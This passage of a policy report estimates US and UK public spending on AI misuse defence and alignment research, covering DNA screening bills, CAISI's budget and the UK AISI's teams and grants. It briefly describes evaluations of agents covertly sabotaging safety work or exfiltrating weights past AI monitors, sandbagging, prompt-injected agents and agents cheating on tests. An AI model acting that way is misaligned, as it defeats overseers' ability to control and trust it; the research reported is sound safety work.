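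NIST has spent several years developing ways to measure what screening software can detect, and it led the American group that worked on an international standard published in 2024. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes the programme as a response to the potential misuse of AI in DNA synthesis, so this work counts as AI-specific misuse defence by its stated purpose.

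The clearest figure for DNA synthesis screening is in H.R. 3029, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2025. It would authorise $5 million a year for screening tools and standards from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2030, or $25 million in total, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The funding would come out of a larger sum authorised for NIST's laboratories, so other research might have to shrink.

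The $5 million may be too little for NIST's current duties. The sponsors wrote the bill 18 months before the new policy made the agency responsible for verifying screening software and probing suppliers for weaknesses. But NIST could start this work with existing staff and laboratory funds, in which case the government would be spending money on screening without a separate budget line for it.

A more ambitious bill provides no money. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would make screening compulsory for everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. It would audit suppliers, send them test orders at random, and create a way to compare suspicious orders across companies without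 exposing confidential information. Courts could fine organisations that broke the rules up to $750,000 and individuals up to $500,000.

The Senate bill would also have NIST test screening methods, study models that predict a sequence's function, and set up a secure environment for trying out new biosecurity tools. It authorises no money for any of this, so Commerce and NIST would need funding from a separate law or their existing budgets. Companies would pay to comply.

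The Senate bill is also hard to classify. It refers to a growing ability to design new sequences but never mentions AI. If classified by stated purpose, screening under the bill would be general defence, while nearly identical screening under the 2024 framework was AI-specific. Treating screening as general defence is easy to justify because companies were already screening orders two decades ago. The choice hardly affects the spending comparison while the known sums are this small.

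The House has its own bill on mandatory screening, H.R. 10197. NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with the Senate bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Until a law passes, the November policy remains an executive measure that a later president can revise.

### Screening rules in the UK

British guidance published in October 2024 asks for much the same checks. Suppliers should verify every customer, look for dangerous sequences and keep records of orders that contain them for at least three years. They should also ask customers to update their details every 18 months. A user who orders something that could count as a harmful substance under British law must carry out a risk assessment.

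The guidance is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins note that it lacks an enforcement mechanism like the American funding condition. The new US policy has widened that difference. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would be stronger than either, requiring every business selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with penalties of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue.

American rules may affect what British laboratories can buy. The United States accounts for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers must meet American standards to sell to federally funded customers there. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. This assumes that suppliers would screen all their customers, not only the American ones.

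Britain's voluntary guidance and the US funding condition both cost their governments little. British public spending in this field goes instead to programmes such as the AI Biosecurity Lab, which has a published funding figure.

### The large biodefence accounts

Most American biodefence money pays for preparations that would help after an outbreak begins, and a large part of it goes to three accounts at the Department of Health and Human Services. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests whose commercial market is too small. Project BioShield buys such products before an emergency. The Strategic National Stockpile stores medicines and equipment for states that run short.

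For fiscal 2024, Congress appropriated about $1 billion for BARDA, $825 million for Project BioShield and $980 million for the stockpile, or roughly $2.8 billion in all. These amounts indicate the scale of spending but are not the current budget. Congress set the fiscal 2026 amounts in Public Law 119-75, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* uses as the baseline for its fiscal 2027 recommendations.

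Other agencies add to the total. The National Institutes of Health funds research on dangerous pathogens, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention watches for outbreaks. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops detectors, protective equipment and medical treatments for troops. The Department of Homeland Security has paid for biological detection through its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction office. The 2027 budget request would move much of that office's work into CISA, so adding cyber and biological defence spending together could count that work twice.

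Project BioShield and the stockpile cover chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies as well as biological ones, and much of the stockpile would be equally useful in a natural epidemic. Gronvall sees this breadth as a strength. She calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or man-made.

Her argument is also the best reason for counting these accounts as protection against AI misuse. A vaccine works just as well if the attacker had help from a chatbot. It would also work if an AI system outside human control had released the pathogen, so by the same reasoning it would count as a defence against loss of control. The stated-purpose rule avoids this difficulty by treating the accounts as general defence. Congress created them either before the anthrax letters of 2001 or in their aftermath,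 and would have reason to fund them even if AI had never existed.

### How much responds to AI?

Some of the work these accounts fund may well be a response to AI. BARDA could, for example, choose a vaccine project partly because its officials expected AI to make a certain virus easier to produce. An outsider would struggle to find that reason in a budget document.

In its statement, the Senate committee defines a "program, project, and activity" as an item to which an appropriations law or its accompanying reports assign a dollar amount. Agencies must send Congress a spending plan at that level of detail within 45 days of a bill becoming law. The plan must therefore show any AI-related project to which Congress gives its own amount, but if officials start the project within a larger account, they can report just the account's total.

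Projects that only use AI as a tool, such as designing an influenza vaccine with machine learning, do not count as a response to AI misuse. CAISI's tests of whether AI models can assist with chemical or biological weapons are much more clearly related to misuse, but they belong to a different budget.

This leaves screening standards as the most identifiable AI-related part of American biodefence, with $5 million a year proposed. The true AI-related amount is probably higher, because some health and defence projects must take AI into account, but any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

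### Tallies across agencies

*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013–FY2014* (2013), by Tara Kirk Sell and Matthew Watson, puts total proposed federal biodefence spending for fiscal 2014 at $6.69 billion, across several departments including Health and Human Services, Defense, Homeland Security and Agriculture. Most of the money was for programmes that also had other goals, such as infectious disease research and hospital preparedness, and only a small share was for programmes devoted solely to biodefence.

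They counted both kinds of programme but reported them separately, so a reader can use either a narrow total or a broad one. The totals do not show how much of a shared programme is for biodefence. Later articles in the same series widened the subject to "health security" and placed biosecurity beside separate categories for pandemic disease, chemical threats, radiological and nuclear threats, and general preparedness. A programme could therefore count as biodefence in one year's article and as general preparedness in a later one, even if its work had not changed.

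The Cotton and Klobuchar bill would produce a more limited official survey. It would give OSTP 90 days to list every federal programme and legal power for biosecurity and biosafety, find overlaps and identify gaps in funding. The bill does not require a spending total, but the list would settle some arguments about which programmes to count in one.

### What each count does to the comparison

The effect of these choices is easiest to see if we hold government spending on alignment research fixed at a hypothetical $10 million a year.

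| What counts as misuse defence | Annual amount | Spending ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All biodefence in Sell and Watson's tally, fiscal 2014 proposal | $6.69 billion | 669 |
| BARDA, Project BioShield and the stockpile, fiscal 2024 | About $2.8 billion | About 280 |
| An assumed 1% of those three accounts | About $28 million | About 2.8 |
| Screening standards, if Congress funds H.R. 3029 in full | $5 million | 0.5 |

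The first two rows use figures from different years that are not adjusted for inflation, so the difference between them does not measure growth or decline. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more important, because the government appears to spend hundreds of times as much on misuse defences as on alignment if all biodefence is counted, but only half as much if just screening is counted.

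The third row shows how sensitive the result is to the share of the three health accounts attributed to AI, which nobody can look up. Each percentage point adds about $28 million, more than five times the sum proposed for screening standards. An analyst who thought that AI justified 10% of the accounts would get a ratio of 28 without finding any new programmes.

Even the last row overstates spending, because it counts an authorisation that Congress has not enacted. It also leaves out what companies pay to screen their orders. If the government took over and paid for this screening, the ratio would rise, although the public might be no better protected.

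## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests advanced AI models for the US government. Published figures for its annual budget range from $10 million to $100 million, and only the lowest is backed by an enacted funding law. Most of the work NIST plans for CAISI concerns misuse of AI or competition with China, and the plan sets aside nothing for alignment research by name.

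### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The voluntary agreements also provided for joint research on safety risks and ways to reduce them.

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced the centre's current name in June 2025. He said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department made CAISI the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. It also told the centre to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

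The word "demonstrable" in the centre's instructions favours work on misuse, because criminals already use AI, while the evidence for loss of control comes mostly from laboratories. The centre therefore has good reason to test first whether a model can help a hacker.

The department also asked CAISI to look for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. Testing for a backdoor is technically similar to testing for a deceptive model, because in both cases the system behaves well until some condition is met. But a person plants a backdoor on purpose, so the work is closer to misuse defence.

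Lutnick could change the centre's name and mission by announcement because no statute defined either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a legal basis, with the stated aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation. The bill would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

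### The competing budget figures

| Annual figure | Where it comes from | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 law | A ceiling on CAISI's part of NIST's AI money |
| $11 million | NIST's baseline for fiscal 2027 | What NIST counts as CAISI's existing funding |
| $27 million or $28 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | What the White House wants CAISI to have |
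| $20 million | House bill covering fiscal 2027 to 2032 | An authorisation, which provides no money |
| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill | A proposal that its sponsor withdrew |
| At least $55 million | Statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 law | All of NIST's AI work, including CAISI |

Congress first set aside up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024, and did the same in fiscal 2026. Large majorities in both chambers passed the fiscal 2026 law, and the President signed it on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement that lawmakers published with the law, under which NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand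 that work through CAISI.

The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could spend more on AI and less on CAISI without departing from the statement. People who repeat the figures tend to drop both qualifications. For example, the advocacy group ARI (2026), in a letter to House appropriators that more than 20 other organisations signed, wrote of $55 million for NIST's AI work "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI.

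NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the AI total for 2026 at $56 million, which meets the minimum, and CAISI's existing base at $11 million, which is $1 million over the maximum. The statement's wording may explain the excess. Lawmakers provided the $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts, and NIST could read that as an addition to money the centre already had.

The White House wants to add $16 million to this base in fiscal 2027, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June 2026 presentation by two NIST officials, instead shows CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million.

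Inflation probably explains the difference. NIST's submission adds $947,000 to the agency's whole AI line to cover rising costs, then a further $16.053 million for the expansion. Together these make exactly $17 million, the increase in the presentation. If Gates and Szakal reached their figure this way, they credited CAISI with an adjustment meant for all of NIST's AI work. In that case the $27 million total is better for CAISI alone, though outsiders are more likely to repeat the $28 million figure.

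The House bill would authorise less than the White House has requested. It allows $20 million a year for six years, or $120 million in all. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored it, called that level "insufficient" for the number of duties the bill gives the centre. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill with the lower figure on 25 June 2026. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure and would work with the sponsors to find one.

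The $100 million is the weakest evidence of spending among these figures. No committee voted for it, and even if the amendment had passed, it would only have allowed Congress to provide the money later. The figure could also be multiplied by the bill's six years to get $600 million, which is 60 times the most that CAISI could receive under the 2026 statement.

Obernolte had already included CAISI in a broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). This discussion draft from early June places the centre in a title on governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which makes it more contentious than a bill about one small office.

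### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

Neither chamber's 2027 funding bill for NIST had become law by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. Gates and Szakal report that the House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the White House requested. Their presentation gives no separate House amount for CAISI.

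The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November. In the accompanying report, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee names AI among the fields of research it wants NIST to support.

The bills themselves fund large accounts, while directions about a body as small as CAISI normally appear in a committee's report, as they did in the 2026 statement. Negotiators can change those directions before the final version, so a figure from either committee would be another proposal.

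Temporary funding keeps NIST running until 11 December 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final levels as unsettled. The most recent full-year figure Congress has agreed for CAISI is "up to $10 million", so a comparison of actual public funding should use that figure.

### The $55 million mistake

*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that CAISI's share of the $55 million for 2026 is $10 million, with the other $45 million going to other AI research. A reader who saw only the title, and knew CAISI as the former AI Safety Institute, could reasonably assume that it was receiving the full amount, which would overstate its allocation by a factor of at least five and a half.

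The other $45 million pays for work that NIST would do even if CAISI did not exist. NIST develops guidelines, benchmarks and technical standards for the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. It also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to manage the risks of their AI products. ARI lists interpretability among the subjects that NIST's AI money supports, though NIST does not publish the amount. A little of the $45 million may therefore be closer to alignment research than CAISI's own testing is.

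Even a correct appropriation figure can overstate spending. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million in contracts, salaries and other obligations. The $12.8 million gap was larger than CAISI's entire annual allocation. NIST had the equivalent of 67 full-time employees for 81 AI positions that year, and this shortage probably accounts for part of the underspend.

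NIST may not have lost the money, because it can carry some unused funds into the next year. It planned obligations of $70 million for AI in 2026, $14 million more than its new appropriation. Spending would rise by more than 80% between the two years if measured by obligations, but by about 10% if measured by appropriations. NIST does not show CAISI's share of either figure.

### What the 2027 request would buy

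The increase for CAISI is the only programme increase in NIST's 2027 request. Excluding projects that individual lawmakers added, the agency's budget would fall from about $1.18 billion to $854 million. Quantum science would lose about a third of its funding and fundamental measurement research about a fifth. The White House evidently values CAISI, which counts against any claim that it has neglected the centre.

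The biotechnology line would fall by 35%, to $38 million. NIST's new work on DNA synthesis screening would probably draw on its biotechnology staff. The same request could therefore strengthen the government's testing of AI models for biological risk while weakening the screening work, which is a defence against people who misuse those models.

NIST assigns $11 million of the new $16 million for CAISI to rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million is for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

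The submission lists the subjects of the expanded work as cyber security, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and their weaknesses, and the state of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The list does not include alignment or loss of control.

NIST wants 34 new positions at CAISI, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. An "AI research scientist" could work on deceptive models, but NIST gives no sign that it intends to hire for that. The scientists would earn between about $144,000 and $169,000, far below what leading AI companies pay for similar skills, so CAISI may struggle to fill the jobs even if Congress funds them. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, and Obernolte withdrew a proposal to remove the cap.

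Salaries and benefits would take only about $5.1 million of the increase in the first year, partly because NIST assumes that it will fill the positions gradually. Another $3 million would go to research contracts, $1.8 million to equipment and about $830,000 to grants. The expansion would thus pay mainly for the government's own testing, and universities or non-profit groups seeking money for alignment research could expect little from it.

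NIST would measure the results by counting published reports on frontier models. It expects to issue eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to 12 and five by 2029. This target gives CAISI a reason to keep publishing, but it counts every report on a frontier model equally, whether the report is about Chinese chatbots or about whether American models resist correction.

The White House has also told agencies to stop paying to publish research results unless a statute requires it or a federal agency approves in advance. NIST presents this as a way to avoid paying journals for research that taxpayers have already funded. The rule should have little effect on reports that CAISI posts on NIST's website, but CAISI's scientists may publish fewer papers elsewhere.

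### Has CAISI worked on loss of control?

Some of CAISI's work bears on loss of control, though most of it was done for other reasons. In late 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They measured how well each model could assist with biology and cyber attacks, and how well it could develop software and AI systems.

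The last of these tests is relevant to both dangers. A model that can do AI research on its own could speed up progress beyond what its developers can supervise, and it might be better at evading their controls. The ability to write software is also useful to criminals. But testing what a model can do is not clearly alignment research, unlike finding out whether it is inclined to act against its operators or making it less inclined to do so.

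CAISI's best-known evaluation under its new name, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost, security and political censorship. The centre found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that researchers had planted to divert them from the user's task.

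This finding is about misuse, even though an agent that abandons its user's task looks out of control. The agent in the experiment was obeying an attacker, and in real use a person would have to write the malicious instructions. The tests for political censorship concern neither misuse nor loss of control as this report defines them. They measure whether a model repeats the Chinese government's views, which its developer might have intended it to do.

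CAISI's closest work to alignment research is its study of cheating by AI agents. Its researchers described agents that passed tests by unintended means, such as looking up the answers online. This is a mild case of the misalignment that can occur when a stand-in goal poorly matches the intended one. CAISI's immediate purpose was to make its test scores accurate. The work would more clearly count as alignment research if CAISI had also studied how to train the behaviour out of a model.

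The government has given CAISI one explicit role in alignment research. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended, but did not fund, a programme on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack, which DARPA would lead with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. NIST's 2027 submission cites the Action Plan as the basis for expanding CAISI, but the tasks it funds are the tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and of Chinese models.

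The lack of any reference to alignment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people asking this administration for money have reason to use its vocabulary. The groups behind ARI's letter include FAR.AI, which researches alignment, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, yet they asked for more money for NIST and CAISI mainly on the grounds of American innovation and competitiveness. CAISI's managers may have similar reasons to describe a test for deceptive behaviour as a test for security vulnerabilities. The budget documents show what the White House is willing to fund openly, but they are a less reliable guide to the work individual scientists do.

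### How to classify CAISI

CAISI is a mixed programme, with misuse defence as its largest identifiable purpose. It has also done some work relevant to loss of control and retains a role in the Action Plan's alignment programme, but it does not publish how its money is divided between misuse and loss of control. Based on the 2027 request alone, there is a good case for classing the cyber, chemical and biological testing as AI-specific misuse defence. However, NIST does not give a separate amount for that testing, because the $11 million for rapid testing also covers general assessments of what models can do.

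Much of CAISI's work fits none of the four classes. For example, measuring how far Chinese developers lag behind American ones may be useful to the government, but it doesn't defend against misuse or make models easier to control. Counting CAISI's whole budget as spending on misuse defences or alignment research would therefore overstate what the country spends on them.

CAISI has no documented spending on alignment research. The true amount is probably a little above zero, since some staff have studied how models cheat. One-tenth of the $10 million ceiling for 2026 would be $1 million, enough to employ four or five scientists at NIST's rates of pay and benefits. That amount is plausible for a small testing centre, but it is only a guess. A share above a quarter would be hard to reconcile with the tasks NIST lists.

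Alignment's share of CAISI's spending could shrink as the centre grows. If CAISI were spending $1 million on alignment now, received the full 2027 request and spent all the new money on the tasks NIST has named, alignment's share would fall from 10% to less than 4%.

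## The UK AI Security Institute and its Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a stated budget of £66 million a year. At October 2026 exchange rates that is about $89 million, almost nine times the maximum Congress allowed for its American counterpart, CAISI, in fiscal 2026. AISI does not publish how much of its budget goes to alignment research, but £10 million to £30 million a year is a reasonable estimate. It also leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund of more than £27 million that includes money from companies, charities and other governments.

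### From £100 million to £66 million a year

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. They told him the pace of development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November he announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park.

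Misuse was part of the institute's work from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* placed both safety and security within the institute's scope. It also argued that only governments could test models for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. This gives a state institute a particular reason to work on misuse. A university can study whether a model deceives its overseers, but it would struggle to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

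The taskforce's initial £100 million was a single sum, while the £66 million on the AI Security Institute's *About* page is for each financial year. AISI therefore receives more in two years than the taskforce initially received in total. The page names an interim director who had left by November 2026, so the £66 million figure probably predates the additional £120 million that the Treasury announced in October.

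AISI once said it had over 30 technical staff and now says it has more than 100. Its £66 million budget divided by 100 is £660,000 per technical staff member, far more than a researcher's salary. Much of the budget must therefore go to other things, such as computing, contractors, grants, and policy and operations staff, so a team's headcount would be only a rough guide to its cost.

The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, through the national AI Research Resource and the programme to build an exascale supercomputer. That figure is the cost of machines that AISI shares with other researchers, so adding it to AISI's budget would overstate the institute's spending by a factor of more than 20. The access is still valuable, because AISI would otherwise have to rent more computing from commercial suppliers.

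### What AISI's teams work on

AISI's research agenda, written in 2025, covers eleven areas. Based on their stated purposes, four concern misuse, two concern loss of control, four concern both, and one concerns neither.

| Research area | What the team does | Danger addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests how much models help with hacking | Misuse |
| Dual-use science | Assesses the misuse risks of models that are good at science | Misuse |
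| Criminal misuse | Tests whether models help with crimes such as embezzlement | Misuse |
| Safeguard analysis | Tries to break the protections on models and improve them | Misuse |
| Control | Tests ways to monitor and restrict models that may be misaligned | Loss of control |
| Alignment | Looks for ways to ensure that models are honest | Loss of control |
| Autonomous systems | Tests whether models can evade human control, and whether they tend to | Both, but mostly loss of control |
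| Human influence | Studies how AI can persuade, deceive and manipulate people | Both |
| Science of evaluations | Improves the methods and statistics behind model tests | Both |
| Capabilities post-training | Brings out a model's full abilities so that tests do not understate them | Both |
| Societal resilience | Tracks the effects of widespread AI use on jobs, markets and public services | Neither |

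The control team builds close copies of the code and infrastructure that leading AI developers use. In these copies, its researchers give an AI agent a legitimate task and a harmful one to carry out unnoticed, such as sabotaging safety research or stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They then measure whether safeguards, such as another AI system watching the agent, detect the harmful task.

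The alignment team wants to prevent models from attempting such things at all. It looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a model will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has converged on the intended solution. One method it studies is debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially more time to refute. The team hopes to find debate rules that avoid this problem, and plans experiments to check whether the theory holds for real models.

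The autonomous systems team's work is the hardest to classify. Its remit covers both dangers, but nearly all the work it describes concerns models acting on their own. It has built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out model weights while doing legitimate work and avoiding detection by an AI monitor. The team also studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Work on sandbagging and on whether models tend to resist control is clearly alignment research, but the self-copying tasks, like CAISI's capability tests, are harder to count as such.

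The human influence team has run a game in which a detective questions another player to work out that player's gender. An AI system can play either role, so the researchers can measure how well it deceives people. A fraudster could exploit this ability, and AISI also regards it as an important step towards loss of control. Other work by the team, such as research on whether people benefit from a chatbot's advice about their health or careers, concerns neither danger.

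The safeguards team's work on hijacked agents counts as misuse defence because a human attacker plants the instructions, as in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models. Societal resilience is listed under neither misuse nor loss of control because most of its subjects, such as over-reliance on AI and changes in the labour market, don't require an attacker or a system that people cannot stop. Of its subjects, market instability caused by interacting AI agents comes closest to loss of control.

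In a 2025 letter about the institute, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

### How the Alignment Project works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025, with a deadline of 10 September. Its official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, set out two main questions. The first was how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, which is the aim of control research. The second was how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

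Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. AISI also invited proposals from researchers who might never have worked on AI, in disciplines such as cryptography, computational complexity and cognitive science.

Successful applicants could receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and the funders would consider larger projects. The Alignment Project also offered credits for cloud computing and commercial AI models. Researchers could get help from AISI's alignment staff in planning and carrying out their projects. Private investors offered venture capital to start-ups that wanted to sell alignment products, but this was not public grant money.

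The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. It worked with these applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the government announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. The projects cover fields including mathematics, economics and learning theory (the mathematical study of how machines learn).

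Fewer than one applicant in 13 received a grant, which counts against a suggestion in a 2024 forum discussion that nobody knew how to spend more on alignment. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the first round's average grant of roughly £450,000 would have cost about £18 million. Some were presumably too weak to fund, and large grant funds attract researchers who relabel work they already wanted to do. But AISI had judged all 41 good enough to develop in detail, so more money could probably have funded more research.

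### How much of the £27 million is UK public money

The government launched the fund with over £15 million and announced a total of over £27 million seven months later. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If both totals cover the same kinds of support, about £6.4 million of the increase came from other sources.

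| Part of the total | Amount | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund at launch, July 2025 | Over £15 million | UK and Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, charities and investors |
| OpenAI's contribution | £5.6 million | OpenAI |
| Rest of the increase by February 2026 | About £6.4 million | Microsoft and others |

Three UK public bodies are among the backers: AISI itself, the main public research funder UKRI, and ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research that also runs its own AI safety programme. The government has not published how much each gave. Together they gave less than £21.4 million, because that is what remains of the total after subtracting OpenAI's money, and other backers contributed too.

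All three UK bodies joined at the launch, and the government credited the later increase to OpenAI, Microsoft "and others". If the UK bodies added nothing after the launch, their share is at most about £15 million. It could be smaller if the launch total included contributions in kind. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic also provided computing. Research Connect lists the credits as an addition to the £15 million, but AISI says that the £27 million supports computing as well as people and time. If the launch total included all of Amazon's credits, the other backers together contributed only about £10 million of it.

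A plausible range for UK public money is therefore £5 million to £15 million, with £10 million as a working figure. The lower end is a judgement that the three UK bodies together are unlikely to have given less than a third of the launch fund, because AISI led the project and recruited the other funders. Using the headline total as British public spending would overstate it by a factor of nearly two if the true figure is £15 million, and more than five if it is £5 million.

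The February announcement does not give the length of the grants. If researchers spend the money over two years, the working figure is £5 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's regular budget.

### What happened to the second round

In the same announcement, the government promised a second round "due to open this summer". AISI now says on the project's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

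The two statements conflict, but the website's is almost certainly the later one, because the same page reports over £27 million in awards to more than 60 projects and the government did not announce the first awards until February. AISI therefore seems to have postponed or dropped the second round after the government promised it. It has not published a reason. A shortage of applicants is unlikely to be the reason, since AISI turned away more than 700 in the first round.

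AISI expects to run other academic grant programmes, so alignment researchers may still receive public money through them. For now, the £27 million is the total for one round.

### The Challenge Fund and the Systemic Safety Grants

AISI launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million. This was less than a fifth of the Alignment Project's eventual total and slightly less than OpenAI contributed to that project. The fund was the first grant scheme under the institute's new name, and it accepts research on both misuse and human oversight. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists hardening critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping capable systems under human control among the fund's aims.

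Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for between 25 and 100 projects. The largest grant is less than half the average Alignment Project award. The fund is open to academic institutions and non-profit organisations worldwide, but not to start-ups. Applicants must propose work that would not happen without the grant, and an AISI researcher helps shortlisted applicants refine their plans.

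The Challenge Fund is a mixed programme because AISI has set no separate amounts for misuse and oversight. Human oversight is one of its four research challenges and would get £1.25 million if each received an equal share, but the actual amount depends on which proposals AISI accepted.

Researchers usually receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting that they have met agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. Actual spending therefore lags behind the announced £5 million, and a project that misses its milestones may not receive its full grant.

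AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants mainly funded research on how AI might disrupt systems such as finance, health care and energy. The grants database Granted AI lists a budget of £8.5 million for the programme, including £4 million for its first phase. AISI chose 20 projects. Most of this work resembles the societal resilience area of AISI's research agenda, so it is neither misuse defence nor alignment research.

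### Estimating alignment's share of AISI's budget

AISI's research agenda gives no budgets or staff numbers for individual teams. The simplest estimate assumes that each of the eleven areas costs the same and divides the whole £66 million, including overheads, equally between them.

| Areas counted as alignment research | Share of budget | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Control and alignment | 18% | £12 million |
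| Those two and autonomous systems | 27% | £18 million |
| Those three and half of the other areas that serve both purposes | 41% | £27 million |

The middle row is the best starting point. It includes some capability testing by the autonomous systems team that is not alignment research, but leaves out work elsewhere that helps alignment researchers, such as better statistics.

The largest source of error is the assumption that every team costs the same. Much of the alignment team's work is mathematical theory, which needs little computing, while the cyber team hires specialists to probe models by hand and the safeguards team runs large numbers of attacks. AISI also keeps its work on dual-use science out of the published agenda, so that team could be much larger than outsiders assume. If the control, alignment and autonomous systems teams cost half as much, on average, as the other eight,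 their share would fall to 16%, or about £10 million. If they cost twice as much, it would rise to 43%, or about £28 million. The estimate is therefore given as a range of £10 million to £30 million, with a central figure of £18 million.

The count of areas also depends on how AISI divides its work. Its *About* page gives only seven examples of research areas and omits dual-use science and criminal misuse. On that list, control, alignment and autonomy make up 43% of the areas instead of 27%, even though the budgets are the same.

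A count of publications would probably overstate alignment's share of spending, because AISI can publish a proof about honesty more freely than a method for getting weapons advice from a model. Job advertisements show where the institute is growing rather than what it already spends.

Grant totals provide a partial check on the estimated alignment share of AISI's budget. The Alignment Project accounts for two-thirds of the £40.5 million in the three grant programmes, but much of its money comes from outside the UK government. Counting only its UK public money, using the working figure of £10 million, lowers the alignment share to 43% of £23.5 million, ignoring any oversight projects in the Challenge Fund. This share is at the top of the range for AISI's whole budget. But grants are a poor guide to the rest of the institute's spending because one large round can dominate the total for years.

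AISI may have paid its contribution to the Alignment Project from its regular £66 million. Adding the project's UK public money to the £18 million estimate could therefore count some of that money twice.

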